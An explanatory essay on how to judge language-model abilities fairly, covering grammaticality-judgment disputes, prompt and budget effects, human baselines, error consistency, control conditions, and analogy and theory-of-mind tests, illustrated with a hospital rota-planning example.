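Two research teams used these methods on overlapping sets of sentences and reached opposite conclusions. Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, gave three OpenAI models 80 sentences, half of them grammatical, and asked each model ten times whether each sentence was grammatically correct. The models were right in 57% of their 2,400 answers. They said yes 75% of the time and often changed their answers when asked again. The 80 native speakers who took the same test did much better.

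*Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions* (Hu, Mahowald and colleagues, 2024) compared the probabilities that models gave to paired sentences differing only in the relevant point of grammar. The models gave the grammatical version a higher probability nearly every time. The exception was sentences with one clause nested inside another, on which people had also scored below chance, at 47%.

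The same model can produce both results. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 95% for each correct sentence and 85% for each incorrect one. If it always gives its more probable answer, it will say "yes" to everything and score 50%. But it still gives "yes" a higher probability for the correct sentence in every pair.

In *Reply to Hu et al* (2024), Leivada, Günther and Dentella objected that people had judged one sentence at a time, so models should too. They also pointed out that fewer than half of the sentences in the new test came from their original test. They then looked for a probability cutoff that would separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The best cutoff classified only 58% to 60% of the sentences correctly.

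Failing to find a probability cutoff that separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences is weak evidence that a model doesn't know grammar, because a sentence's probability also depends on its meaning. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) argues that the probabilities of the two kinds of sentence should therefore overlap. "I eated an apple" could easily be more probable than a correct sentence about a manuscript missing a page, because people write about eating apples more often. Comparing two nearly identical sentences, one grammatical and one not, removes most of the difference in meaning. *Language Models as Models of Language* also concludes that the negative results need to be heavily qualified.

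Leivada and colleagues are right, though, that choosing the better of two sentences is different from judging a single sentence. A linguist can use pairs to test whether a model has picked up a rule, but an editor who wants a proofreader needs the model to flag a bad sentence without a good one to compare it with.

Hu and colleagues also tested this ability. They gave models the exact question that people had seen and asked them to answer C for correct or N for not correct. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 beat the human participants, while two of the original models stayed near chance. Leivada and colleagues criticized the scoring, which had accepted "I will be meeting with John and Karen C" as a correct answer because it ended in C. The original sentences had also been online for some time, so the newer models may have seen them in training. Even so, an editor in 2024 would have been wrong to reject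 GPT-4 because of its predecessors' results.

A similar dispute arose over short reading puzzles, after researchers scored models on their yes-or-no answers. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* (2025) measured the models' probabilities instead and found that Llama-2-70B favored the right answer on every item.

### Reasoning time and tools

A language model that writes out its reasoning adds to the text it is working from, and the added steps can change what it writes next. GPT-6 Astra's score on the standard ARC-AGI-3 setup, for example, depended heavily on its reasoning effort. In 2023 the linguist Roni Katzir argued that a language model's failures directly reflect its competence, and that more time and resources would not help it. Hu and Levy take this to mean that a given model always assigns the same probabilities to the next word after the same text, but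 written reasoning changes that text.

More reasoning doesn't necessarily make a model much less sensitive to the prompt. When Romanou and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.5 reason step by step, it corrected about 2.4 wrong answers for every right answer it changed to a wrong one. But typos, missing words and extra spaces still lowered its accuracy by 2.38 points, compared with 2.79 points without the reasoning.

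*From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review of OpenAI's models, warns that benchmark results for later models can also depend on which tools those models have. Tools can change what a test measures. A model that can run code may count the letters in a word by writing a one-line program. That suits a user who wants the number, but a researcher who wants to know what the model has learned about spelling should turn the tool off. The hospital manager should allow whatever tools the staff will have.

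Evaluators who compare models on equal budgets also have to decide what to make equal, such as the number of tries or the money spent. Suppose one model costs $1 per rota and gets 80% of them right, and another costs 10 cents and gets 30% right. The expensive model wins if each gets one try. But if each gets $1, the cheap model has ten tries and a 97% chance of producing at least one valid rota, assuming that its tries are independent and a program can pick out the valid one. Supporters of either model could choose the comparison that favors it, so the manager should choose before seeing any scores.

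### What a failed search can prove

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer who experimented widely with GPT-3 in 2020, argued that the text a model generates can prove the presence of knowledge but not its absence. GPT-3 might fail because the prompt was badly written or had too few examples, or because the settings were wrong.

A comment on the blog post *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* describes an extreme case. If an evaluator sets the temperature (the amount of randomness in a model's choices) to zero, the model always picks the most probable token, so it keeps giving the same answer. If that answer is wrong, a thousand repeats will all fail. The same model might be right almost every time if the evaluator let its answers vary and then ranked them.

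A successful result can also be misleading. Critics had complained that GPT-3 gave serious answers to nonsense questions, and a user responded with a prompt that invited it to reply "Yo be real" to them. Ernest Davis, who had tested GPT-3 with Marcus, tried a similar prompt on meaningful questions and found that GPT-3 sometimes replied "Yo be real" to those as well, and said "I don't know" to many quite easy ones. The prompt had apparently made GPT-3 more likely to reject questions in general, so its success on nonsense was weaker evidence that it could tell nonsense from sense.

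A problem with Gwern's argument is that if no failure ever counts, nobody can support the claim that a model lacks an ability. If a skeptic reports a hundred failed prompts, an enthusiast can always reply that the next one might work, and no test could show that the enthusiast is wrong.

Failed prompts can be evidence that a model lacks an ability, even though no number of them can prove that every possible prompt would fail. The strength of that evidence depends on how well the tester searched. Suppose a skilled tester with a day to spend would find a working prompt 80% of the time if the model had the ability, and would wrongly report success 5% of the time if it didn't. A failed search then has a likelihood ratio of 0.20/0.95, or about 0.21, so an enthusiast who was 80% confident that the model had the ability should drop to about 46%. If one quick prompt would work only 30% of the time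 on a capable model, with the same 5% rate of false success, its failure should lower the enthusiast's confidence only to about 75%.

The manager can estimate the 80% figure by giving the tester ten difficult tasks that the model is already known to do with the right prompt, without revealing those prompts. If the tester finds prompts that work for eight of them, 80% is a reasonable estimate for similar tasks.

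### Setting an equal budget

A skeptic can make a claim that a model can't do a task testable by stating how much time and money people used, for example, "With a day's work and $200, nobody could get the model above 50%." An enthusiast can refute this by doing better within the same limits. If someone later succeeds with a month and $20,000, the original statement is still true, but it no longer supports the broader claim that the model can't do the task.

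Testers should use the same budget to look for a model's successes as for its failures. Sclar and colleagues' program FormatSpread splits a fixed number of tries evenly between searching for the best prompt format and searching for the worst, and concentrates each search on the formats that look most promising for it. Testing GPT-3.5 with 320 formats cost less than $10 per task on average.

The hospital manager could set aside 40 rotas for trying out prompts and 100 for the final test. An enthusiast and a skeptic each get a budget of one day, 20 prompts and $200. The enthusiast looks for the prompt that works best, and the skeptic looks for a clear, ordinary prompt that works badly. A colleague who hasn't seen the scores checks that all the prompts ask for the same thing. Both use their full budget even if their first prompt gives the result they hoped for. Each then picks one prompt and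 runs it once on the 100 test rotas. The manager also tests ten prompts written by staff who would use the system, and reports their mean score beside the other two scores.

The right budget depends on the claim. A busy ward manager may realistically spend ten minutes on a prompt, while a company building a scheduling product could spend weeks. Someone checking whether a model could help criminals build a weapon should try at least as hard as a determined criminal would. When a test compares two models, both need the same amount of tuning. If a developer spends a month on prompts for its own model and ten minutes on a rival's, any difference in scores partly reflects the difference in effort.

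## Comparing the model's errors with human errors

Some mistakes remain even after a skilled tester has tried many prompts. Suppose a model that usually draws up good rotas puts one nurse on two wards at once. A skeptic might argue:

1. Anyone who can plan a rota does not double-book a nurse.
2. The model double-booked a nurse.
3. So the model can't plan a rota.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and the rota shows that the model double-booked a nurse. But experienced ward managers do this too, so a skeptic who insists that nobody competent makes this mistake has to say that those managers can't plan either. Evaluators therefore need to know how often competent people make an error before treating it as disqualifying.

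### Believable conclusions and invalid arguments

Logic is a good place to compare the model's errors with human errors, because an argument is either valid or not. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2025) includes two useful examples. The first is "All flowers need water. Roses need water. Therefore roses are flowers." The second is "All insects need oxygen. Mice need oxygen. Therefore mice are insects." Both arguments have the same invalid form, but people are more likely to accept the one about roses because its conclusion is true. Psychologists call this a content effect, meaning that people reason better when what they already believe points to the right answer.

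An evaluator's estimate of how often competent reasoners err can greatly change how much a model's error should lower their confidence in it. In a 1983 experiment by Jonathan Evans and colleagues, people accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90% of the time. Suppose a system with no grasp of logic would accept them 95% of the time, and an evaluator is initially 80% confident that a model is competent. If they assume a competent reasoner would accept such an argument only 1% of the time, seeing the model accept one should cut their confidence to 4%. If they count the people in the experiment as competent and use the 90% rate, their confidence should fall only to 79%.

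In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) gave the same reasoning problems to 985 people in Britain and five models, including GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2. They wrote new problems so that the models could not have seen them in training.

The hardest problem was the Wason selection task. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. People must choose which cards to turn over to check the rule. The correct cards are D and 7, because a D behind the 7 would break the rule, but many people choose D and 3. The task is easier when the rule is familiar. If drinkers must be at least 21, most people know to check the person with a beer and the 16-year-old.

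| Task | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Complete a comparison, such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then seas are…" | High accuracy, no clear content effect | High accuracy, no clear content effect |
| Judge whether a syllogism is valid | Moderate accuracy, strong content effect | Moderate accuracy, strong content effect |
| Choose two of four cards in the Wason task | No better than chance overall, but better with realistic rules | Generally better than people, with a clear advantage for realistic rules in three of the five |

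Someone who picks two cards at random will be right one time in six, so the people did badly. Offering a later group an extra 50 pence for a correct answer made no significant difference. The slowest 15% of participants, who took more than 80 seconds, beat chance on realistic rules but not on arbitrary ones. Training helps only to a limited extent. Lampinen and colleagues cite an earlier study in which even academic mathematicians got the abstract version right less than half the time.

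If these errors show that the models can't reason, they show the same about most of the participants. One could consistently accept both conclusions, and perhaps few people can reliably do abstract logic, but then the errors don't reveal an ability that people have and the models lack. Lampinen and colleagues suggest instead that abstract reasoning comes in degrees and depends on content in both people and models.

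### Newer models on the same kind of problem

Poddar and colleagues gave 14 newer models 160 syllogisms, half of which used nonsense words such as "blargs" in place of real ones. The table compares accuracy when logic and believability supported the same answer with accuracy when they conflicted.

| Model | Logic and belief agree | Logic and belief conflict | Valid arguments accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
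| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 99.2% | 99.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 99.7% | 91.8% | 91.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85.3% | 53.6% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.0% | 35.2% | 16.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 61.7% | 75.4% | 93.1% |

The results for the weaker models are less informative than they look, because the researchers counted nonsense conclusions as unbelievable. Given the mix of arguments in the test, a program that always answered "invalid" would score 78% when logic and belief agreed and 26% when they conflicted. It would appear to have a large belief bias even though it ignored content. Llama 3.2 3B called about nine in ten arguments invalid, which could explain most of its gap. Gemma 3 27B called most arguments valid, which could explain why its gap is reversed.

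This problem doesn't affect the conclusion about the best models. Four of the 14 scored at least 97.5% even when logic and belief conflicted, so their content effect had almost disappeared on simple syllogisms. No people took the test, so it can't show exactly how far ahead of people these models were. The effect may persist in other kinds of problem. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) cites work that found it across various rules of propositional logic, which deals with words such as "if", "and" and "or". But the errors of GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 are no longer typical of the best models, so they don't prove that today's models can't reason, or that they reason the way people do.

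### People had practice and the models had none

In the sentence "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are red", one clause is nested inside another. "Holds" has to agree with "man", and "are" has to agree with "keys". Many linguists regard the ability to handle such nesting as central to human language. *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues, 2021) tested this ability in four sizes of GPT-2 by comparing the probabilities the models gave to the right and wrong forms of each verb.

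The models made almost no errors on the inner verb when the sentence didn't include "near the cabinet". When the phrase was added, they did worse than chance if "man" was singular and the nouns on either side were plural, as in "the keys that the man near the cabinets holds". In an earlier study by the same group, people also found the inner verb harder than the outer one but stayed above chance. Lakretz and colleagues concluded that the models fell short at processing nested structure.

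*Language Models as Models of Language* explains that the comparison favored people, who had received instructions, examples and feedback, while the models saw only the test sentences. In 2023 Andrew Lampinen put several example sentences in the prompt of a larger model, Chinchilla. With these examples, it did better than the people had, even in the hardest conditions. According to Millière and Rathkopf, it also did well on sentences nested more deeply than any tested on people.

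Lampinen then reexamined the human results. Even after their training, people seemed to perform near chance the first few times they saw a difficult structure. In the original comparison, therefore, people had practice that the models lacked.

Chinchilla had examples and is also much bigger than GPT-2, but size alone doesn't explain the improvement. GPT-3 is bigger than either, and it also failed to beat chance in the hardest condition when it had no examples.

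The examples may have taught Chinchilla the pattern instead of revealing what it already knew, but people's training could have taught them the pattern too. A fairer test would record how both do on their first hard sentence, then give both the same practice and test them again. It could also limit the practice to easier sentences, so that neither could copy the answer to a hard sentence from an example.

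### Fair comparisons between different kinds of mind

Psychologists who study infants and animals have long had to separate what their subjects know from what they can do. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that appears to float than at one resting on a surface. Apparently they expect objects to fall, and drop things because they have poor control of their hands. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) argues that researchers should take the same care with machines, and describes three ways to do so, all from research on image recognition.

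One way to compare a model's errors with human errors more fairly is to put people under the model's constraints. Some networks have to pick a label for an image from a fixed list and can't answer "none of these". They label some patterns of visual noise as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle, which looks absurd to people. When researchers made people choose from such labels, the people agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict.

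Researchers can also give the model human limitations. Changes to a photograph that are too small for people to see can make a network classify a cat as a dog. One team looked for changes that would still make networks misclassify an image after it had passed through a model of the human retina. The altered cat photographs looked doglike to people as well, and people who saw them only briefly tended to call them dogs.

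A fair comparison sometimes requires testing people and models on different materials. People can recognize an object from a small piece of a photograph, but their accuracy drops suddenly once the piece shrinks below a critical size. Neural networks show a similarly sudden drop when tested on pieces chosen to suit them. Their accuracy had seemed to decline gradually because they were tested on pieces chosen to suit people.

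A fair comparison can also confirm a difference. Nine image networks performed at or near chance at judging whether two shapes were the same, a task that people find trivial. People and networks chose between the same two answers, and poor eyesight could not explain why people did better. Firestone took this as a sign of a deep difference. Others had suggested that networks need feedback connections, which send information back to earlier stages of processing, for such tasks. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) found in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* that networks might not need them. A real difference between people and today's networks may therefore not be a limit on networks in general.

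### An inflated picture of people

Unfair comparisons often persist because nobody checks how well people do. Cameron Buckner calls this anthropofabulation, a term from research on animals. *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* (Buckner, 2021) describes experiments in which children sat on a caregiver's lap while chimpanzees faced strangers from behind Plexiglas. Researchers who assume that human intelligence doesn't depend on such comforts are likely to overlook this difference in conditions.

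Buckner applies this to the complaint that neural networks need far more examples than people do. Human vision takes in at least ten distinct images a second, so an infant who plays with a new toy for ten minutes gets about 6,000 views of it from different angles, and the brain may replay them many times during sleep. Buckner concludes that tens of thousands of examples might be a fairer count than one.

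That figure is a rough guess, and a learner surely gets less from thousands of similar views of one toy than from pictures of thousands of different toys. The argument shows that "one example against millions" is the wrong comparison, but not that infants and networks learn equally efficiently. Buckner also left language out of the paper, so its specific rebuttals apply to vision and games, though its warning is more general.

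Benchmark answer keys can contain the same mistake. For *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026) gave 117 people questions from nine benchmarks on subjects such as irony, morality and social situations. On average, people's answers matched the official ones only 69.7% of the time. They matched 88% of the time on simple ethical questions, but 45% of the time on whether a remark was supportive, which is below the 50% expected from guessing.

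An evaluator who assumed people would score close to 100% would think a model scoring 75% was below human level, when it was actually above it. Not all the disagreement between people and the answer key comes from human error. In one case, "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" was labelled unsupportive in the key, but people on average rated it fairly supportive. For questions like this, Ying and colleagues recommend comparing the model's answers with the whole range of human answers instead of a single official one.

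### When a human error still counts against a model

A skeptic can accept all this and still have good reasons to worry about a model's mistakes. People and models can make the same kinds of mistake at very different rates. If ward managers double-book a nurse in one rota out of 200 and a model does it in one out of five, the fact that people do it too doesn't excuse the model's error rate. The consequences can also differ. A manager's typical slip may leave a shift one nurse short, while the model's may leave a ward with no nurses overnight.

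Errors are also more dangerous when they happen together. Suppose a hospital introduces a new rule about rest, and each of its 40 ward managers independently has a 5% chance of misreading it. On average two wards will get a bad rota, and there is almost no chance that all 40 will. If the hospital instead uses one model with one prompt, and the model has a 5% chance of misreading the rule the same way for every ward, the average is still two bad rotas, but either all 40 wards will get a bad rota or none will.

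This also affects the value of a second opinion. If three managers vote on how to read the rule, the majority will be wrong about 0.7% of the time. If three copies of the model always make the same mistake, the majority will be wrong 5% of the time, and asking more copies won't help. Real copies usually vary a little, so asking several would help some, but less than asking several managers.

Some jobs also require better than human reliability. Accountants make arithmetic mistakes, but nobody would buy a calculator that made them as often. A model that makes the same errors as people may still have the ability being tested, but it may not be reliable enough for the job.

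The same error can also have different causes, and the cause affects how to fix it and what else is likely to go wrong. A person may accept the argument about roses because they didn't stop to think. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) cites research on the inner workings of models, which found that models learn ways of reasoning that don't depend on content but are entangled with their knowledge of the world. A person might do better with more time, while a model might need different training.

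### Human-like errors are not proof of human-like thought

Enthusiasts can make the opposite mistake and conclude that a model thinks the way people do if it accepts the same bad arguments. The same errors can occur without the same reasoning, as when a student copies a classmate's wrong answers.

Lampinen and colleagues offer two explanations for the content effects in models. The models may have copied human mistakes from their training text. Or people and models may both have learned to rely on believability because it usually works, since most of what people encounter, and most of what models have to predict, is believable. The errors would be the same under either explanation, so they can't show which is correct. The researchers propose changing the models' training data and checking whether the effect changes too.

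Suppose a model that reasons as people do would accept an invalid but believable argument 80% of the time, and a model that has only learned to imitate human answers would do so 75% of the time. If an evaluator starts out thinking the two are equally likely, seeing a model accept one such argument should raise their belief that it reasons as people do from 50% to only about 52%.

Looking at errors in more detail can provide better evidence. In the study by Lampinen and colleagues, the syllogisms that people found hard also tended to be hard for the models, even among arguments of the same type. But in the Wason task, people and models made different errors. People often picked the two cards named in the rule, such as D and 3. The models did this less often and were more likely to pick a card like F, which has no bearing on the rule. This difference is uncertain, because some models' errors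 looked more like people's when the researchers scored the answers another way.

A model doesn't need human-like errors to be good at a task. Ying and colleagues distinguish human-level performance, which means doing as well as people, from human-like performance, which includes making similar mistakes. Human-like errors can be useful in a model that simulates how voters or customers will respond, but not in one that checks proofs.

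### How people react when a machine errs

People may also judge the same mistake differently depending on who made it. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to predict outcomes such as how well business students would do. Participants could stake a bonus on either a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. Those who had seen the model make forecasts, including some wrong ones, were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it forecast more accurately than the person. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistakes.

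Later work found that people don't dislike algorithms in general. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported that people usually relied more on numerical advice when told it came from an algorithm than when told it came from people. National security professionals relied less on the algorithm than other people did, which made their estimates less accurate.

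The two findings are compatible. People may trust an algorithm until they see it fail, then abandon it too quickly. An evaluator who has only heard about a model might therefore overrate it, and one who has just seen it fail might underrate it. These experiments used numerical forecasts and estimates, so the findings may not apply to chatbots, which can apologize and explain themselves. But an evaluator can easily check for the bias by asking whether they would have drawn the same conclusion if a colleague had made the mistake.

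### Measuring a human baseline

A human baseline is the measured performance of people on the same test under comparable conditions. For the rotas, the hospital manager could give the 100 test weeks to experienced ward managers as well as to the model. Both should get identically worded rules and the same worked examples. If the managers can use a spreadsheet that flags clashes, the model should be able to run code. The same program should check every rota, with no allowance for what a manager "obviously meant".

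Some test conditions can't be matched exactly for people and models. Lampinen and colleagues made both pick exactly two cards, but people could change their minds before continuing, while the models had to give both choices at once. Researchers should report such differences and which side they probably favored.

The choice of people matters as much as the conditions. *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive* (Collins, 2024) warns that a weak baseline can make a model look better than it is. In one study it describes, raters judged 78% of ChatGPT's answers to medical questions to be good or very good, compared with 22% of physicians' answers. But the physicians had been replying to strangers on Reddit, so their answers are weak evidence of how well they would do in a consultation. The right baseline depends on the decision. If the model would replace experienced managers, the hospital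 should test experienced managers under their normal working conditions.

Suppose that the model gets 83 of the 100 rotas right and the managers get 88. Because both worked on the same weeks, the results can be broken down further:

| | Managers' rota valid | Managers' rota invalid |
|---|---|---|
| **Model's rota valid** | 76 | 7 |
| **Model's rota invalid** | 12 | 5 |

Only the 19 weeks in which one side succeeded and the other failed can show which is better. The managers succeeded in 12 of these and the model in seven. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still happen about 36% of the time, so the managers' five-point lead may be luck.

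The table also shows whether the two sides fail on the same weeks. They had the same result, both valid or both invalid, in 81% of weeks. With success rates of 83% and 88%, they would agree about 75% of the time even if their failures were unrelated. A standard measure of error consistency divides the extra agreement by the most extra agreement possible:

(0.81 − 0.75) / (1 − 0.75) = 0.24

A score of 1 would mean that the model and the managers always failed on the same weeks, and a score of 0 would mean that their failures overlapped no more than by chance. The score was 0.24, and most of the model's failures came in weeks that the managers handled correctly. The hospital might do better by having a manager check the model's rotas than by using either alone, if managers are as good at spotting bad rotas as they are at avoiding them.

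## Finding out why a test was passed or failed

In the hospital's comparison, the model produced valid rotas for 83 of the 100 test weeks. An enthusiast will look closely at the 17 failures and may well find an excuse for some, such as a confusing date format. A skeptic will wonder whether the 83 passes are genuine. Both are right to check, but people tend to stop once they have explained away the results they dislike.

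The manager can test each suspicion by running a control condition, a version of the test that differs from the original only in the suspected factor. A control is useful if the rival explanations predict different results for it.

| Result | Possible explanation | Control | What to expect if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Contamination: the rotas were in the training data | Use weeks the hospital has never published | The score falls |
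| Pass | Shortcut | Change a detail that makes the usual answer wrong | The model still gives the usual answer |
| Pass | Lenient scoring | Have an expert check the passes | Some break a rule |
| Fail | Auxiliary factor, such as the date format | Remove it and leave the planning as hard as before | The score rises |
| Fail | Scoring error | Have an expert check the failures | Some are valid |
| Fail | Unsolvable item | Search every possible rota by computer | No valid rota exists |

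Researchers can search for contamination directly only if a developer has published its training data. Otherwise they can compare models' scores on old and new test items. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) does this with AIME, a US mathematics competition. People scored higher on the 2025 questions than on the 2024 ones, so the 2025 questions were probably no harder. The models scored lower on them, which suggests that some of the 2024 questions had been in their training data.

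A model can pass a test on a story it has never seen by relying on a familiar pattern, so the evaluator has to use new stories that also don't follow that pattern.

### Three ways a test can hide an ability

Millière and Rathkopf use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the mistake of assuming that a model's failure always means it lacks the ability being tested. This assumption overlooks auxiliary factors, which are factors other than the ability that can cause a failure. They describe three kinds of these factors.

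The first is an auxiliary task demand, something extra the test requires, such as having to answer questions about grammar as well as having learned it.

The second kind is a limit on computation at test time. A student may fail to solve a problem in their head but solve it at once with pen and paper. Similarly, language models can't solve many multi-step problems if they must answer immediately, and writing out the steps gives them more computation. Millière and Rathkopf also describe an experimental model that can repeat its internal processing without writing anything. It was asked what was too big when someone making lamps from glow sticks and jars needed larger jars. After a few repetitions it favored "jars", and after more it favored the correct answer, "glow sticks". The model and the question were the same, so the earlier wrong answer didn't show that the model was unable to answer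 correctly.

The third kind is interference between mechanisms, as when a bilingual child struggles with a vocabulary test because words from the other language get in the way. Researchers have seen something similar in small networks trained on modular addition, where numbers wrap around as on a clock (9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour clock). One network had learned a general method, but answers it had memorized earlier still interfered. Its score on new sums did not fully improve until further training removed the memorized answers.

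### Solving a problem in a different way

The other type of bias Millière and Rathkopf describe, mechanistic chauvinism, is dismissing a model's success because it solved the problem differently from a person. They ask readers to imagine a model that has learned a general method of addition that no human uses. This model can add because its method works on new numbers, unlike a model that looks up memorized sums and would fail on any sum missing from its list.

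Millière and Rathkopf accept that research has to start from human abilities, but they treat these as a guide to what to look for, not as a list of requirements. Their position responds to the objection that human thought is the only suitable yardstick, because humans are the only undisputed example of thinking with language and models learn from human writing. They add that researchers should use experiments to find out whether a model has an ability. If the definition of an ability included being carried out by a brain, no computer could have it, and testing would be pointless.

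This is a good reply to anyone who rules out machine competence by definition. It doesn't settle how general a method must be to count as competence, and people's methods have gaps too. Human methods are still the right standard for judging the narrower claim that a model solves a problem the way people do.

### When "auxiliary" becomes an excuse

An enthusiast could call the cause of any failure auxiliary, but Millière and Rathkopf limit this with two conditions. The factor must make performance worse, and it must be conceptually separate from the ability being tested.

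Suppose an enthusiast says that the model failed on some rotas only because it had to present them as a table. The manager can ask for a plain list instead. If the model still fails, the table wasn't the problem. If it succeeds, the manager should check that the list didn't make the planning easier, for example by asking a weak model that can't plan rotas to use the same list format. The manager can also ask the model to put a finished rota into a table, which requires no planning. If tables are the problem, it should make mistakes there too.

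An enthusiast whose first explanation fails may propose another. Until one of them passes a test, the original failure should count against the model.

The second condition depends on what the evaluator wants to know. A researcher studying planning can treat the table as auxiliary. But if the hospital's software accepts only tables, making one is part of the job, and the manager should count the failure.

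Millière and Rathkopf think the most direct way to identify an auxiliary factor is to look inside the model. But researchers can find a mechanism there that contributes little to the model's behavior. Few evaluators can look inside a commercial model, so most disputes depend on controls like these.

### Letter puzzles in a scrambled alphabet

If *a b c* changes to *a b e*, what should *m n o* change to? The last letter moves forward two places, so the answer is *m n q*. In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or beat the average person on puzzles like this and on other analogies.

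Skeptics suspected that familiar material had helped GPT-3. *Response* (2023) asked whether the puzzles tested reasoning or the ability to recite training data. It gave GPT-3 and a group of people versions with a scrambled alphabet and larger steps between letters, and GPT-3 did worse on these.

Suppose the alphabet begins *j d q a v m s*. If *j d q* changes to *j d v*, then *d q a* should change to *d q m*. The rule is the same as before, but a model can't rely on its familiarity with the normal alphabet.

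Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell tested the idea more systematically in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). They used alphabets with 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters out of place, and others made of symbols. They also asked separate questions to check that the models understood the new alphabets. The models did worse on the scrambled alphabets, and Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy.

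Webb and colleagues replied that the new puzzles also required counting, which language models did badly. In the normal alphabet a model may know that *q* comes two places after *o*, but in a scrambled one it has to count. If a model can't reason by analogy, it should still fail when it gets help with counting. *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) reports that GPT-4 reached roughly human level when it could run code, and did significantly worse without it.

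This is good evidence for the counting explanation, because GPT-4 still had to work out the rule before it could write a program to apply it. The people had no such program, but they may have needed less help, since anyone who can look back at a printed alphabet can count along it with a finger.

Two further controls would make the case stronger. One is a puzzle that uses the scrambled alphabet but needs no counting, such as deleting a repeated letter. If counting is the only problem, models should do well on it without code. The other is a counting question with no analogy, such as which letter comes two places after *q*. In that case, models should get it wrong.

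These experiments used GPT-3 and GPT-4, so they are a poor guide to current models. The best models now work out the rules of unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3. That is hard to explain as reciting familiar sequences, though the games aren't letter puzzles. People can still disagree about whether an answer found with code shows the model's own ability and whether models and people find the rule in the same way.

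### Stories about false beliefs

Psychologists use the false-belief test to study theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe, want or feel. In one version, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and can't see inside. A child who understands that beliefs can be wrong will say that Sam expects chocolate.

In early 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3.5 did about as well as nine-year-olds on such stories. He argued that researchers must either accept that models have theory of mind or doubt the tests they use on people.

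In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) tested whether GPT-3.5 had followed the stories or only recognized them by changing details so that the usual answer became wrong. In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". Ullman made the bag transparent, so Sam could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still gave "chocolate" a 95% probability as what Sam believed was in the bag.

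Ullman also changed a story in which John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves it to a box. Ullman made both containers transparent, but GPT-3.5 still predicted that John would think the cat was in the basket.

The failures were not completely consistent. The transparent bag story went on to say that Sam was delighted to find the bag, and GPT-3.5 favored "popcorn" as the food she loves eating. An earlier version of Ullman's paper had reported "chocolate" for this prompt too, apparently because an accidental double space had changed GPT-3.5's answer.

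Ullman argued that a few revealing failures should outweigh many successes. If a machine answers 100 easy multiplication questions but can't do 213 × 261, it probably hasn't learned a general method. This inference is reasonable if the harder question adds no other obstacle. But many people who know how to multiply would get 213 × 261 wrong without pen and paper, so a skeptic should let the machine write out its working before concluding that it has no method.

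Newer models can do this. For *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026), De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn wrote new stories based on Ullman's changes, in case models had seen the originals in training. The table shows GPT-3.5's results on the original stories beside newer models' scores on the new ones. A score of 1 means the right answer for the right reason.

| Change to the original story | GPT-3.5, probability of the wrong belief | Claude without reasoning | Claude with reasoning | GPT-5 |
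|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Sam can't read | 98% | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| A friend has told Sam what is in the bag | 97% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label | 87% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Mark tells John that he will move the cat | 97% | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The box and the other container are transparent | 94% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
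| The cat is on the containers instead of in them | 97% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Each score for the newer models comes from only two questions, so small differences mean little. But Claude did better on four of the seven changes when it used reasoning, and no worse on the other three. This fits the idea that limited computation had hidden some of its ability.

All the models did badly on the last two changes. In one new story, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. Claude called this a "classic false belief task" and answered that Adu would look on the chest, although the flower would be in plain sight. De Haan and colleagues suggest that a reader has to picture the scene to notice this, and that would be an auxiliary demand. A skeptic would say that Claude had recognized the standard story and given the standard answer. To decide between these explanations, someone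 could add that Adu sees the flower on the suitcase as he walks in. Claude would then not need to picture the scene, so a wrong answer would suggest that it was following the standard story.

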